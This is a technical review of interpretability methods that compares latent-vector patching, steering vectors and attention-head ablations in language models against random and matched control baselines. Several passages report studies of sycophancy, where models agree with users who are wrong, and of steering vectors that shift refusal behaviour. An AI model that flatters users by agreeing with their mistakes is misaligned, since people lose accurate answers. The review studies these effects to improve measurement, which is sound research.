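The vectors alone restored a little over a third of normal accuracy. Some of the remainder may come from numbers the model reads directly from the question. The last step of the team problem needs only 8 and 16, but if a template's last step reuses one of the original numbers, the model could not solve it from the vectors alone. The averaged question may also disturb the model, in which case 20% is an underestimate.

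How much the latent phase helps is a separate matter. The original CODI paper compared latent reasoning with another model trained only to give answers, but that model had never seen the written solutions CODI learns from. Cywinski and colleagues instead trained one model to answer directly, after latent reasoning or after written reasoning, so that the same weights produced all three results:

| Test | Direct answer | Latent reasoning | Written reasoning |
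|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7% | 41.6% | 42.1% |
| MultiArith | 67.8% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| SVAMP | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 66.9% | 64.8% |

Latent reasoning helped most on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. On GSM8K it gained 4.9 points, while the original comparison with a separately trained model had shown a gain of 24.7 points, so most of that larger gain probably came from training. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained their own three-mode model of the same kind, latent reasoning did slightly worse than answering directly (33.7% against 36.1%).

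They also ended the latent phase early, after zero to five vectors, and measured how much of the reasoning each model needed before its answer stopped changing. PrOntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about which categories something belongs to.

| Base model and test | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, arithmetic | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2 small, ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
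| GPT-2 small, PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any latent vectors. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a single model for all three modes, it scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with and without the vectors. Coconut based on GPT-2 small scores 98.0%, against 76.0% for a separate model that answers directly, but this advantage seems to come from the training. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut uses its vectors to explore several paths at once. The model could still be searching while it reads the question.

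A model can use a vector it doesn't need. If it can work out the answer from the question alone, stopping the latent phase early doesn't reduce accuracy, but the model may still use the vectors when they are present. In that case, vectors with a false value could cause a wrong answer.

### When foreign vectors change little

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Coconut versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They gave each question the latent vectors from another question. Accuracy in LLaMA 3 8B went from 60.9% to 61.0%. When they swapped written reasoning instead, it fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across the four models, swapping latent vectors changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +0.9 points, while swapping written reasoning reduced it by 19 to 50 points.

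They also perturbed the vectors along directions meant to change how a model responds to harmful requests. This worked in at most 9.6% of cases for latent vectors, compared with 12 to 58% for written reasoning. They conclude that Coconut's vectors are placeholders that don't encode reasoning.

That conclusion fits these models on this exam, but it may not extend to arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues had trained the models on PrOntoQA, one of the puzzles on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent vectors unnecessary, and MMLU is mainly a test of knowledge. Accuracy also stayed stable even though the swap changed 8 to 23% of the answers, so some wrong answers must have become right while right ones became wrong. Without donors that match on a relevant property, we can't tell whether the content of the vectors or the disturbance caused those changes.

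Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the opposite interpretation in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They transplanted whole latent sequences between problems, which changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. They still describe the result as transferring a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of the transplants moved the model in the donor's direction. If that figure counts how often the donor's answer became more likely, chance would give about 50%.

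Removing all the vectors changed 10.7% of the answers, about four times as many as transplanting vectors from other problems did. Most of what the model needed from the vectors may therefore have been the same for every problem. This again resembles the toy component P more than a plan for solving a particular problem.

Models may ignore latent vectors because they don't need them during training. In the study of visual reasoning, every model's accuracy on both main tests stayed within two points of its original level under at least one uninformative replacement. Viveiros and colleagues point out that the intermediate images in training were usually just parts of the original picture, so the vectors added little information.

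To test this explanation, they trained models on data in which the vectors did carry extra information. In one version, they masked the relevant part of each picture but still supplied vectors made from it. In the other, the model had to work out how Tetris-like shapes rotate, and the vectors came from an image showing the rotation. "Correct vectors" in the table are those made from the true intermediate image.

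| Latent vectors supplied | Original pictures | Masked pictures | Tetris-like shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct vectors | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| From an unrelated image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |

In the last two columns, accuracy depends strongly on whether the vectors are correct, so the test can detect reliance when it exists. When the model had to produce its own vectors for the Tetris-like shapes, it scored only 33%, because these vectors were nearly the same for every problem. Replacing them with noise would have lowered its accuracy by just 7 points, suggesting that the model hardly used latent vectors. In fact it relied on them heavily, but the ones it produced contained little useful information.

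### Patches that nothing reads

A patch can also have no effect because no later computation uses the patched vector. The six-step CODI model produces seven latent vectors, since the first comes from the opening marker. Each of the first six becomes the input to a latent step. The seventh comes out of the last step, and the next input is the closing marker, so no later step uses it. Overwriting the seventh vector therefore cannot change the answer, which would explain why a random vector did no harm there. The sixth vector does enter one more step, but that step had not improved accuracy.

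The latent phase affects the answer through attention. At each layer, every position produces a key, which helps determine how much attention the position receives, and a value vector. The model stores these keys and values and uses them when it writes the answer. Changing a latent vector can affect the answer only if the vector goes through another step and alters the keys and values stored there.

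This problem also came up in follow-up blog posts on the same CODI model. To steer the model, their author added the difference between the average latent vectors at two positions to its latent vectors, then ran one more latent step so that the change could reach the answer. The steered model generally did worse than the unsteered one, and about as badly as it did with random vectors. Adding similar differences directly to the stored keys and values changed accuracy, and a few combinations improved it. The author speculates that hidden-state steering fails because the answer phase keeps only the keys and values.

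A patch may have no effect because the model never reads the patched state, but that can't explain why steering did harm after the extra step, when the model had read the altered vector. The difference between two positions may not correspond to anything the model uses, and the author also suggests that it may be too noisy. The improvements are weak evidence too, because the posts cover many pairs of positions at several strengths, and some would probably beat the baseline by chance. None of the steering directions stood for a particular number, so there was no predicted answer to check.

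Patching a vector can also have little effect even when the value can be decoded from it. Liang and Pan could decode the intermediate value from all six latent vectors in their small CODI model, but swaps worked mainly at the opening marker and the first two vectors. When they stopped the answer position from attending to the markers and the latent vectors, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Restoring access to any one of the first four latent positions recovered most of the accuracy. The third and fourth vectors can therefore supply the value when the others are blocked. Patching one of them in a normal run leaves the original value in the first two vectors, where the model can still use it.

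## Failed chains of thought: patches against random vectors of equal length

Most of the patches described so far either damaged the model's output or moved it towards an answer the researchers had predicted. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) report patches that turn wrong answers into right ones, and conclude that the patched vectors contain information that solves the problem. But almost any change to the vectors might have helped, so they also tried random vectors of the same length.

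### One vector from a written solution

They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K with two different prompts. One asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other asked for the final number only, without steps. The patching then worked as follows:

1. Run the reasoning prompt and save the residual stream at every layer for every token of the written solution.
2. Run the answer-only prompt on the same problem.
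3. Overwrite the vector at the last token of that prompt with one saved vector from the same layer.
4. Let the model continue writing and check the final number.
5. Repeat for every token of the solution and about half of the layers.

Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without it. Qwen solved 89.2% with reasoning and 19.8% without it. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen. In Llama, this included 205 of the 211 problems that the model had got wrong with written reasoning.

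Counting a problem as recovered if any patch works is generous, because a solution of 100 tokens allows about 1,600 patches in Llama. If random vectors gave the right answer once in 200 independent tries, at least one of 1,600 tries would almost certainly succeed. The success rate of individual patches is more informative. In Llama it was about 20% in the early layers and 30% in the middle and late layers. On problems where the written reasoning had failed, it averaged 12.6%.

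The patched outputs suggest that many of the successes came about because the patch led Llama to write out full reasoning. When it did, the answer was right 62.5% of the time. When it still gave a bare answer, it was right only 10.8% of the time, little better than without a patch. Vectors from the first quarter of the solution, when the model had written little of the calculation, also worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%).

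In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. Llama's written solution miscalculated the number of pears as 29, for a total of 229 fruits. Patching in the vector from the word "find" made the model begin "find the number of pears George has" and calculate 90 + 200 = 290 pears, for a correct total of 490. The vector may have held the solution, or it may only have made the model start explaining. The question was still in the prompt, so the model could have worked out the rest from that.

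In that case the output does rely on the patch's content, but that content is something like "start reasoning here" and not the answer to this problem. Patching in a vector from the written solution to a *different* problem would test this. If the model still answered the question about George's fruit correctly, the patch could not have supplied the solution. Mehrafarin and colleagues always took both runs from the same problem, so they did not test this.

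### Rotating the patched vector

Their control keeps the length of the patched vector and changes its direction. Let h be the original vector, ‖h‖ its length and ĥ = h/‖h‖ its direction. Let û be a random direction at right angles to ĥ. The replacement is

h̃ = ‖h‖ (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

The squared length of the part in brackets is α² + (1 − α²) = 1, so h̃ always has the same length as h. The number α is the cosine of the angle between h̃ and h. At α = 1 the patch is unchanged, and at α = 0 its direction is completely random.

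Mehrafarin and colleagues ran this test in Llama on 100 problems, using the roughly 65,000 patches that had already produced the right answer:

| α | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still right | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

The steady fall shows that direction matters for these patches. Based on the last figure, the paper attributes about a fifth of the effect to general disturbance and the rest to the content of the vector.

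The control left out every patch that had failed, so 20.7% isn't the rate at which random vectors help in general. Mehrafarin and colleagues excluded these patches because noise might turn some failures into successes by chance and inflate the result, but a random control should count those chance successes.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 real patches succeed, and random vectors succeed in 62 (20.7%) of those 300 places. If random vectors also succeed in 35 of the other 700 places, their overall rate is 9.7%, far below the 30% for real patches. If they succeed in 210 of the 700, their overall rate is 27.2%, and real patches have almost no advantage. The published control is compatible with both overall rates.

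To find how often random vectors succeed in general, researchers would need to try them at every combination of problem, token and layer, or at a random sample of these combinations, whether or not the real patch had worked there. They could then compare this rate with the success rate of all the real patches. It would also help to report results separately for problems the model solves without any patch, because a random vector can count as a success on those by leaving the correct answer unchanged.

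The selection also favours the real vectors, which score 100% at α = 1 only because the researchers kept the ones that had worked. Even a real vector from a neighbouring token would probably have scored lower on the same set.

### Choosing cases before seeing the result

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* by selecting cases in which the unpatched model fails. They reworded multiple-choice questions from MMLU and looked for rewordings that made Qwen3-32B change a right answer to a wrong one. For 72 such failures, they moved the vector at the last token in layer 54 halfway back towards its value under the original wording. In each case, they compared this correction with eight random changes of equal length and eight random changes at right angles to it.

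| Change to the vector | Failures corrected | Average change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway to the original wording | 51.4% | +2.153 |
| Random direction | 2.78% | +0.013 |
| Random direction at right angles | 1.56% | −0.005 |

These rates are directly comparable because all three changes were tried on the same failures. The second control adds little to the first because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every random direction is already close to perpendicular to any given direction.

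Besides its content, the real correction has the advantage of moving the model towards a state in which it is known to work, while the random change moves it further away. If the two vectors start a distance D apart, moving halfway leaves them D/2 apart, but a random change of the same length at right angles increases the distance to √(D² + D²/4), or about 1.12D. Restored activations in noised runs present the same difficulty, since a patch may repair a computation without supplying the missing fact.

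To deal with this in Gemma 4 31B, Hu and colleagues used mirror images. Let e be the direction from the reworded state to the original one, and u a correcting direction taken from another example. The mirrored direction is

u_mirror = 2(e·u)e − u

The mirrored direction has the same component along e as u does, but the rest is reversed. Both changes therefore have the same length and leave the vector equally far from its original value. Each of 24 failures was tested with corrections from several other examples, for a total of 96 trials per condition. Real directions succeeded in 5 trials and mirrored ones in 3 when the corrections came from examples reworded in a different way. Each succeeded in 5 when the corrections came from the same kind of rewording. Real directions from other examples therefore had no clear advantage over mirrored ones at equal distance.

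Another control in Qwen used real directions from other questions with the same correct letter, to check whether a patch just pushes the model towards that letter. In 37 failures drawn from 23 questions, a question's own correction succeeded 16 times (43%). The same-letter directions succeeded in 10 of 148 tries (7%), and random directions in none of 148. The advantage over same-letter directions is better evidence of specific content than the advantage over random ones.

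### Equal length is not equal disturbance

A network can barely respond to a long change in one direction and respond strongly to a short one in another. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive how much a small change δ to an internal vector alters the model's prediction:

KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

J describes how the later layers turn a small change at this point into a change in the final vector, and H describes how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to changes in that vector. The ordinary length of δ would determine the disturbance only if G weighted all directions equally. Wang and colleagues found that G weights them very unequally in GPT-2 small.

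Suppose a vector has 1,000 dimensions, and G has the value 100 along ten of them and 0.1 along the other 990. A change of length 1 along a sensitive dimension produces a divergence of 50. For a change of the same length in a random direction, the expected value of δᵀGδ is the average of the 1,000 values, about 1.1. The expected divergence is half that, about 0.55, which is about 90 times smaller than along the sensitive dimension.

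A model's predictions tend to change more when its activations are pushed in directions in which they normally vary. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 6 in different directions and measured the change in the model's predictions over about 2 million tokens. Isotropic random directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere, changed the predictions less than directions matched to the covariance of real activations. Covariance measures how much each entry of the vector varies and which entries vary together.

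Lee and Heimersheim built their matched direction by drawing two random vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and subtracting one from the other. Directions made by subtracting one real activation from another had nearly the same average effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) matches its random vectors in the same way, but pushes the original activation towards the random one. This partly removes the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that such pushes change the output more.

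A better baseline can overturn a conclusion. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned directions. The rewritten activation is slightly wrong, and earlier work had found that this error changed GPT-2's predictions far more than an isotropic random error of the same length, so the errors looked pathological. Lee and Heimersheim compared them with covariance-matched directions instead and found that errors at layer 6 had a fairly ordinary effect, although the match was less close in some other layers. Their results were mainly averages, and the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

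An isotropic random vector can also be too harsh a control. Hu and colleagues found that random changes of equal length badly disrupted Gemma's previously correct answers. Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the whole vector instead of adding to it, so at α = 0 the model loses everything that real activations have in common, as well as anything specific to the problem. Losing that shared part could explain some of the fall to 20.7%. The formula for small changes doesn't apply to a replacement this large, so we can't say in advance whether the control was too gentle or too harsh.

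### Matching the disturbance and the construction

Researchers who steer models have tried to match the size of the disturbance directly. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs to change its behaviour. The vector is often the average difference between activations on answers that show the behaviour and activations on answers that don't.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested such vectors at 109 settings, covering four models and seven behaviours such as refusing requests and agreeing with the user. He compared each with 20 draws from each of three controls:

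- random directions of equal length
- random directions scaled to change the predictions on 48 prompts about other behaviours by about as much as the steering vector did
- label-shuffled directions, which come from the same pairs of answers after a coin toss for each pair decides whether to swap its two labels

The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all three controls averaged close to zero. The controls' averages are weak evidence, because a control direction and its exact opposite are equally likely and their effects tend to cancel. Their spread is more useful. The steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length controls at about 96% of the settings, compared with about 84% for controls of equal disturbance and 72.5% for label-shuffled ones. Twenty draws give only a rough estimate of that percentile.

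*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) explains why shuffled labels make a demanding control. The researchers studied a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes, and drew 320 directions of each kind. All of these directions, including the isotropic ones, changed predictions on neutral prompts by about as much as the steering vector did. The steering vector's effect on the target score was 4.232.

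| Control direction | 95th percentile of effects | Draws with a larger effect than the steering vector | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Within the eight main directions of variation | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Label-shuffled | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The isotropic random vectors had an average effect of 1.120, or 26.5% of the steering vector's effect. If the score responded linearly, opposite directions would cancel and this average would be near zero. Some of the steering effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. The direction also matters, because reversing the steering vector changed the score by −3.898.

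Shuffling the labels often leaves much of the original direction in place. Let d_i be the difference between the two activations in pair i, and u the direction of the average difference. The cosine between a shuffled direction and the original varies around zero with a standard deviation of about

A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

where rms is the root mean square over all pairs. If every pair differed in exactly the same direction, A would be 1, and every shuffled direction would be the steering vector or its reverse. Adding more pairs doesn't solve this. Here A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation 0.577. All four shuffled directions that beat the steering vector had cosines above 0.8 to it.

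A steering vector can fail to beat label-shuffled controls, which still contain much of the same content, yet beat isotropic ones, which barely affect anything the model uses. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely the controls align with the tested direction. In their data, directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the steering vector had 73% of its effect, so beating random directions doesn't show that the chosen one is special.

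### A random direction and a vector for another task

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with more meaningful directions of the same length. They gave models ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then added a vector meant to restore the task. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B had to translate from English to Spanish. In the table, a score of 1 equals the gain from patching in a correct prompt's activations at every later layer.

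| Vector added | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Average change between shuffled and correct prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

If the random direction were the only control, both steering vectors would look specific to their tasks. In Qwen, however, a vector for another task worked at least as well. The random direction helped Qwen and pushed Llama towards the wrong answer, but Shih and colleagues tried only one random direction per model, so this difference may be due to chance.

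The steering vectors were also 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical change between a shuffled and a correct prompt. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to that length, their effects fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. The full-length vectors therefore worked by moving the models much further than the correct examples do.

Even a direction that has a larger effect than random ones may carry something other than the intended content. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering vectors had an average standardised advantage of 4.94 over five random directions of equal length. The advantage was zero when the coding of the answers was reversed, so some of the apparent control over behaviour must have depended on how the test coded its answers.

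Shih and colleagues obtained much clearer evidence of use from a model they had trained to track a state through a series of moves. They changed one hidden part of the recorded state and predicted the state that the next move should produce. The model's next state matched the prediction in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, against about 2% for comparable random edits. When they kept the edit but changed the upcoming move, the next state usually changed as the rules required, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one answer.

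## Attention heads: random heads and unrelated tasks as controls

Researchers who delete whole attention heads usually compare the effect with that of deleting other heads. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang adds several controls and tests them on a simple copying task in GPT-2 small. The model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. After "apple river chair music. apple river chair", the right answer is "music". Huang set each of the model's 144 heads to zero in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell.

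### Zeroing one head or a slice of all of them

Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by an output matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. If z_h stands for the numbers from head h, and W_h for the columns of W that multiply them, the layer's output is

W_1 z_1 + W_2 z_2 + … + W_12 z_12

Deleting head h means setting z_h to zero before this multiplication. This removes one term of the sum and usually changes all 768 entries of the output.

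The code Huang started from zeroed 64 entries of the finished output instead. By that point, the matrix has mixed all 12 heads into every entry, so the code removed part of each head's contribution rather than all of one head's. Suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the matrix forms their sum and difference, (4, 2). Deleting the first head should leave (1, −1), but zeroing the first entry leaves (0, 2).

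The faulty and corrected methods gave almost unrelated results. Across the 144 heads, the effects they measured had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller six-layer model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap. The error is easy to miss because the faulty code runs normally and still produces a ranking. Huang found it in existing code, and the corrected version includes tests to check that it zeroes only the requested head's numbers.

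### Scores with no room to move

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right. It got none right on a second task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the arithmetic score would look undamaged whatever the researcher removed.

Accuracy near its ceiling can fall, but only if the top answer changes. If deleting a head lowers the probability of the right word from 60% to 40%, and no other word exceeds 30%, accuracy stays the same while the log-probability falls by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Huang therefore ranked the heads by log-probability.

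### Held-out prompts and other heads

Picking the five largest of 144 noisy measurements favours heads that scored high by chance. Even if no head had any real effect, the top five would average about two standard errors above zero. Huang therefore chose the heads using 100 prompts and measured their effect on another 100. The ranking of all the heads was nearly the same on both sets (rank correlation 0.974). On the second set, zeroing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces its probability by about a third.

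The comparison groups were 1,000 random draws of five heads. Performance fell by 0.029 nats on average across these draws, and no draw produced a drop as large as 0.412. The p-value is (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws.

Four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers. Their output feeds into all later layers, so perhaps deleting any early head would have done as much harm. To check this, Huang made another 1,000 draws, replacing the selected heads with others from the same layers. The average harm was 0.051 nats, and again no draw reached 0.412. Comparisons of this kind don't always show a difference. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined heads thought to help a model interpret ambiguous words. In a model with 410 million parameters, deleting them did harm, but by the end of training it did no more harm than deleting the comparison heads.

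A single comparison head or a single random draw can mislead. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, used a layer of the language model Gemma 4 31B, without retraining it, to control a simulated robot. Deleting one head lowered the robot's success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while deleting a comparison head from the same layer lowered it to 46.7%. The first head ranked fourth when Bektursun tested all 32 heads in the layer. Its effect was 3.2 times the comparison head's in the first test, but averaged 1.82 times over five training runs.

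Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, measured how much random draws can vary. They studied a model that answers questions about images and redirected the attention of 100 heads at a time, first towards the part of the image with the right answer and then towards a part with a wrong one. Their score is the difference in the probability of the right answer between the two. Random sets from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84. None of the 12 sets that earlier methods would have selected did significantly better than its random counterparts. An earlier study that redirected attention in this way had compared its heads with only one random draw, which could have scored unusually high or low by chance.

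Even with many random draws, finding that the selected heads do more damage than random ones is little evidence of *why* a head matters. Huang selected the most damaging heads out of 144, and the ranking was stable, so a random draw could match them only if it contained mostly the same heads. The control confirms that disturbing a few heads does far more harm than disturbing the others.

A harder test is to compare a set of heads with others chosen to do damage. Kadir and Sonntag blocked heads from attending to the image at all. For two sets of heads that attend to an object while the model reads its name, this lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12. The drop never exceeded 0.025 when they blocked attention-sink heads, heads that mostly attend to text, whole layers or random sets of up to 400 heads. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of these heads paid little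 attention to the image to begin with, but random sets with the same amount of attention to the image didn't reproduce the effect either.

### An unrelated task

If deleting a head merely disrupts the model, it should harm other tasks too. Huang measured the damage to arithmetic and subtracted it from the damage to copying. The arithmetic losses in this table can be calculated from the other two columns.

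| Model and heads | Loss on copying (nats) | Loss on arithmetic (nats) | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, selected | 0.412 | 0.273 | 0.139 |
| GPT-2 small, random | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| DistilGPT2, selected | 0.586 | 0.094 | 0.492 |
| DistilGPT2, random | 0.080 | 0.057 | 0.023 |

In GPT-2 small, the selected heads' difference of 0.139 was not clearly larger than that of random heads (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 prompts per task, having decided beforehand to report it whatever the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274, although disturbing the selected heads still harmed copying far more than disturbing random ones. In DistilGPT2, the difference was clear (p = 0.001).

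A larger disturbance should widen the gap between the losses on two tasks even if their ratio stays the same, so it helps to compare the ratios. In GPT-2 small, deleting the selected heads harmed copying 1.5 times as much as arithmetic, and deleting random heads harmed it about 1.6 times as much, though the second figure comes from very small losses. We would expect similar ratios if deleting the selected heads just disrupted the model more. In DistilGPT2, the ratios were about 6 for the selected heads and 1.4 for random heads, so a larger general disturbance is a poor explanation there.

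A task that GPT-2 small performs about as well as copying would be a better control than arithmetic. The model can't do these sums, so a lower log-probability on them doesn't mean that it has lost an ability. The same small fall in the right answer's logit also lowers its log-probability almost twice as much on arithmetic as on copying, which could make the effect look less specific to copying than it is. This is because the log-probability falls by 1 − p times the fall in the logit, where p is the answer's probability, and the average log-probability corresponds to a p of about 0.44 for copying and below 0.001 for arithmetic.

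*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing the heads most important for translation reduced translation quality about twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers. It also hurt performance on a multiple-choice exam that required no translation, again more than removing random heads did. The paper suggests that translation reuses general-purpose computations, but general disruption to the model would have produced the same result.

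A head could pass every control in Huang's experiment without carrying any information about the prompt. The toy component P, which always outputs 5, shows how:

| Control | What it rules out | How P could pass |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | The head ranked high by luck | Deleting P does the same harm on every prompt |
| Random heads | Any head would do as much harm | Few other heads supply a constant that the model needs |
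| Heads from the same layers | The whole layer is fragile | P's neighbours may be harmless to delete |
| An unrelated task | The harm extends to everything | Only copying may need the constant |

In the last case, the damage is specific to copying, but the head still doesn't carry the word to be copied. These controls all compare where or when a deletion does harm, but none of them tests whether the answer changes to match when the head is given a different value.

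### Heads with equally large weights

Heads also differ in how strongly they write to the residual stream. Deleting a head with larger output weights can change the stream more, and the heads a study selects often have larger weights than average. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, controlled for this in a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

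Pandey looked for heads whose output changed most between correct and incorrect user opinions, and also between true and false statements. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 208 heads ranked near the top on both measures. Zeroing them raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements true or false only went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong.

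The control was to zero other heads with equally large output weights. The table gives the change in the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing.

| Model | Selected heads | Heads with equal weight norms | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |
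| Phi-4 | +0.99 | −0.56 | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

In Gemma, the selected heads had over six times the effect of heads with equal weights. In Mistral, the matched heads produced about 70% of the effect. A comparison with ordinary random heads would not have revealed this, because those heads had close to zero effect in Mistral.

Heads with equally large weights don't necessarily cause equal disturbance. Pandey selected heads because their output varied a lot on these prompts, but a head with large weights can still write little on the same prompts. Matching heads by the size of their output would be a stricter control.

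Deleting the heads in Qwen3-8B reduced agreement from 100% to 39%. If the heads signal that the user is wrong, deleting them should have increased agreement. Pandey suggests that the direction depends on how readily a model agrees before the deletion. Agreement could also rise or fall if the deletion disrupts the model and it falls back on a default answer.

The accuracy test is evidence against such a collapse in Gemma but not in Qwen, which scored 50% both before and after the deletion. If half the statements were true, guessing would also score 50%, so accuracy had no room to fall. In Llama-3.3-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their means raised agreement by only 3 points. Pandey attributes this to the low starting rate of 3.5%, but a low rate has room to rise, and removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised it by 27 points.

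### Selective damage and substituted values

When patching changes a model's answer to match the donor run, the change is harder to attribute to disruption. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave models three-word patterns in which the third word repeats either the first (the first rule) or the second (the second rule). Given only two words and no examples, Gemma 2-2B repeated the first word in 1% of cases and the second in 8%. Wessel then patched in the outputs of 16 heads from donor runs with ten examples. The model repeated the first word in 56% of cases when the donors followed the first rule, and the second word in 73% when they followed the second. When Wessel patched random heads from first-rule donors instead, the model repeated the first word in less than 1% of cases.

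The comparison with random heads shows that the choice of heads matters. The same prompt also got different answers depending on the donor's rule, which is better evidence that the model uses what the heads carry. These donors contained the same two words as the prompt, so they might have supplied the answer itself. But in Llama 3.1-8B, patching a group of heads thought to carry the rule worked almost as well when the donors contained entirely different words (36% against 39% for the first rule).

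Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) combined selective damage with a substituted value in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged the residual stream in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages.

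They first zeroed this subspace at one early layer and compared the effect with zeroing a random subspace of the same dimension. Zeroing the count subspace greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. A random subspace, like a random direction, is a weak baseline. The difference between line breaks and other tokens is more informative, because both losses come from the same damaged model and general disruption should have made other tokens harder to predict too.

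Line breaks might still be unusually easy to disrupt, so the researchers also substituted other counts. In one prompt, the last line had 42 characters and the width was about 50, leaving too little space for the next word, "aluminum". They changed the activation a to

a − μ_42 + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation for count c. Making this change within the six dimensions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same two tests worked on a later two-dimensional subspace that represents the number of characters *remaining* on the line.

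### When a disrupted model scores better

Scoring line breaks separately made the result clear. Averaging over all tokens can instead create a difference that has nothing to do with the task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, found such a case when they compared solutions to maths problems from GSM8K with Wikipedia articles. They moved the output of every layer in either the first or the last third of a model 20% of the way towards its average. The model then had to predict the token three places beyond the text it had read. With D for the fall in accuracy, their measure is

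[D_early(maths) − D_early(prose)] − [D_late(maths) − D_late(prose)]

A positive value seems to mean that early layers matter especially for maths. All three models gave one:

| Tokens scored | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Spaces only | +0.52 | +0.82 | +0.72 |
| All except spaces | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

The whole positive effect came from spaces. In "The answer is 9", these models treat the space before the number as a separate token. Such spaces made up 8 to 9% of the tokens the models had to predict in the maths texts, but less than 3% in the articles.

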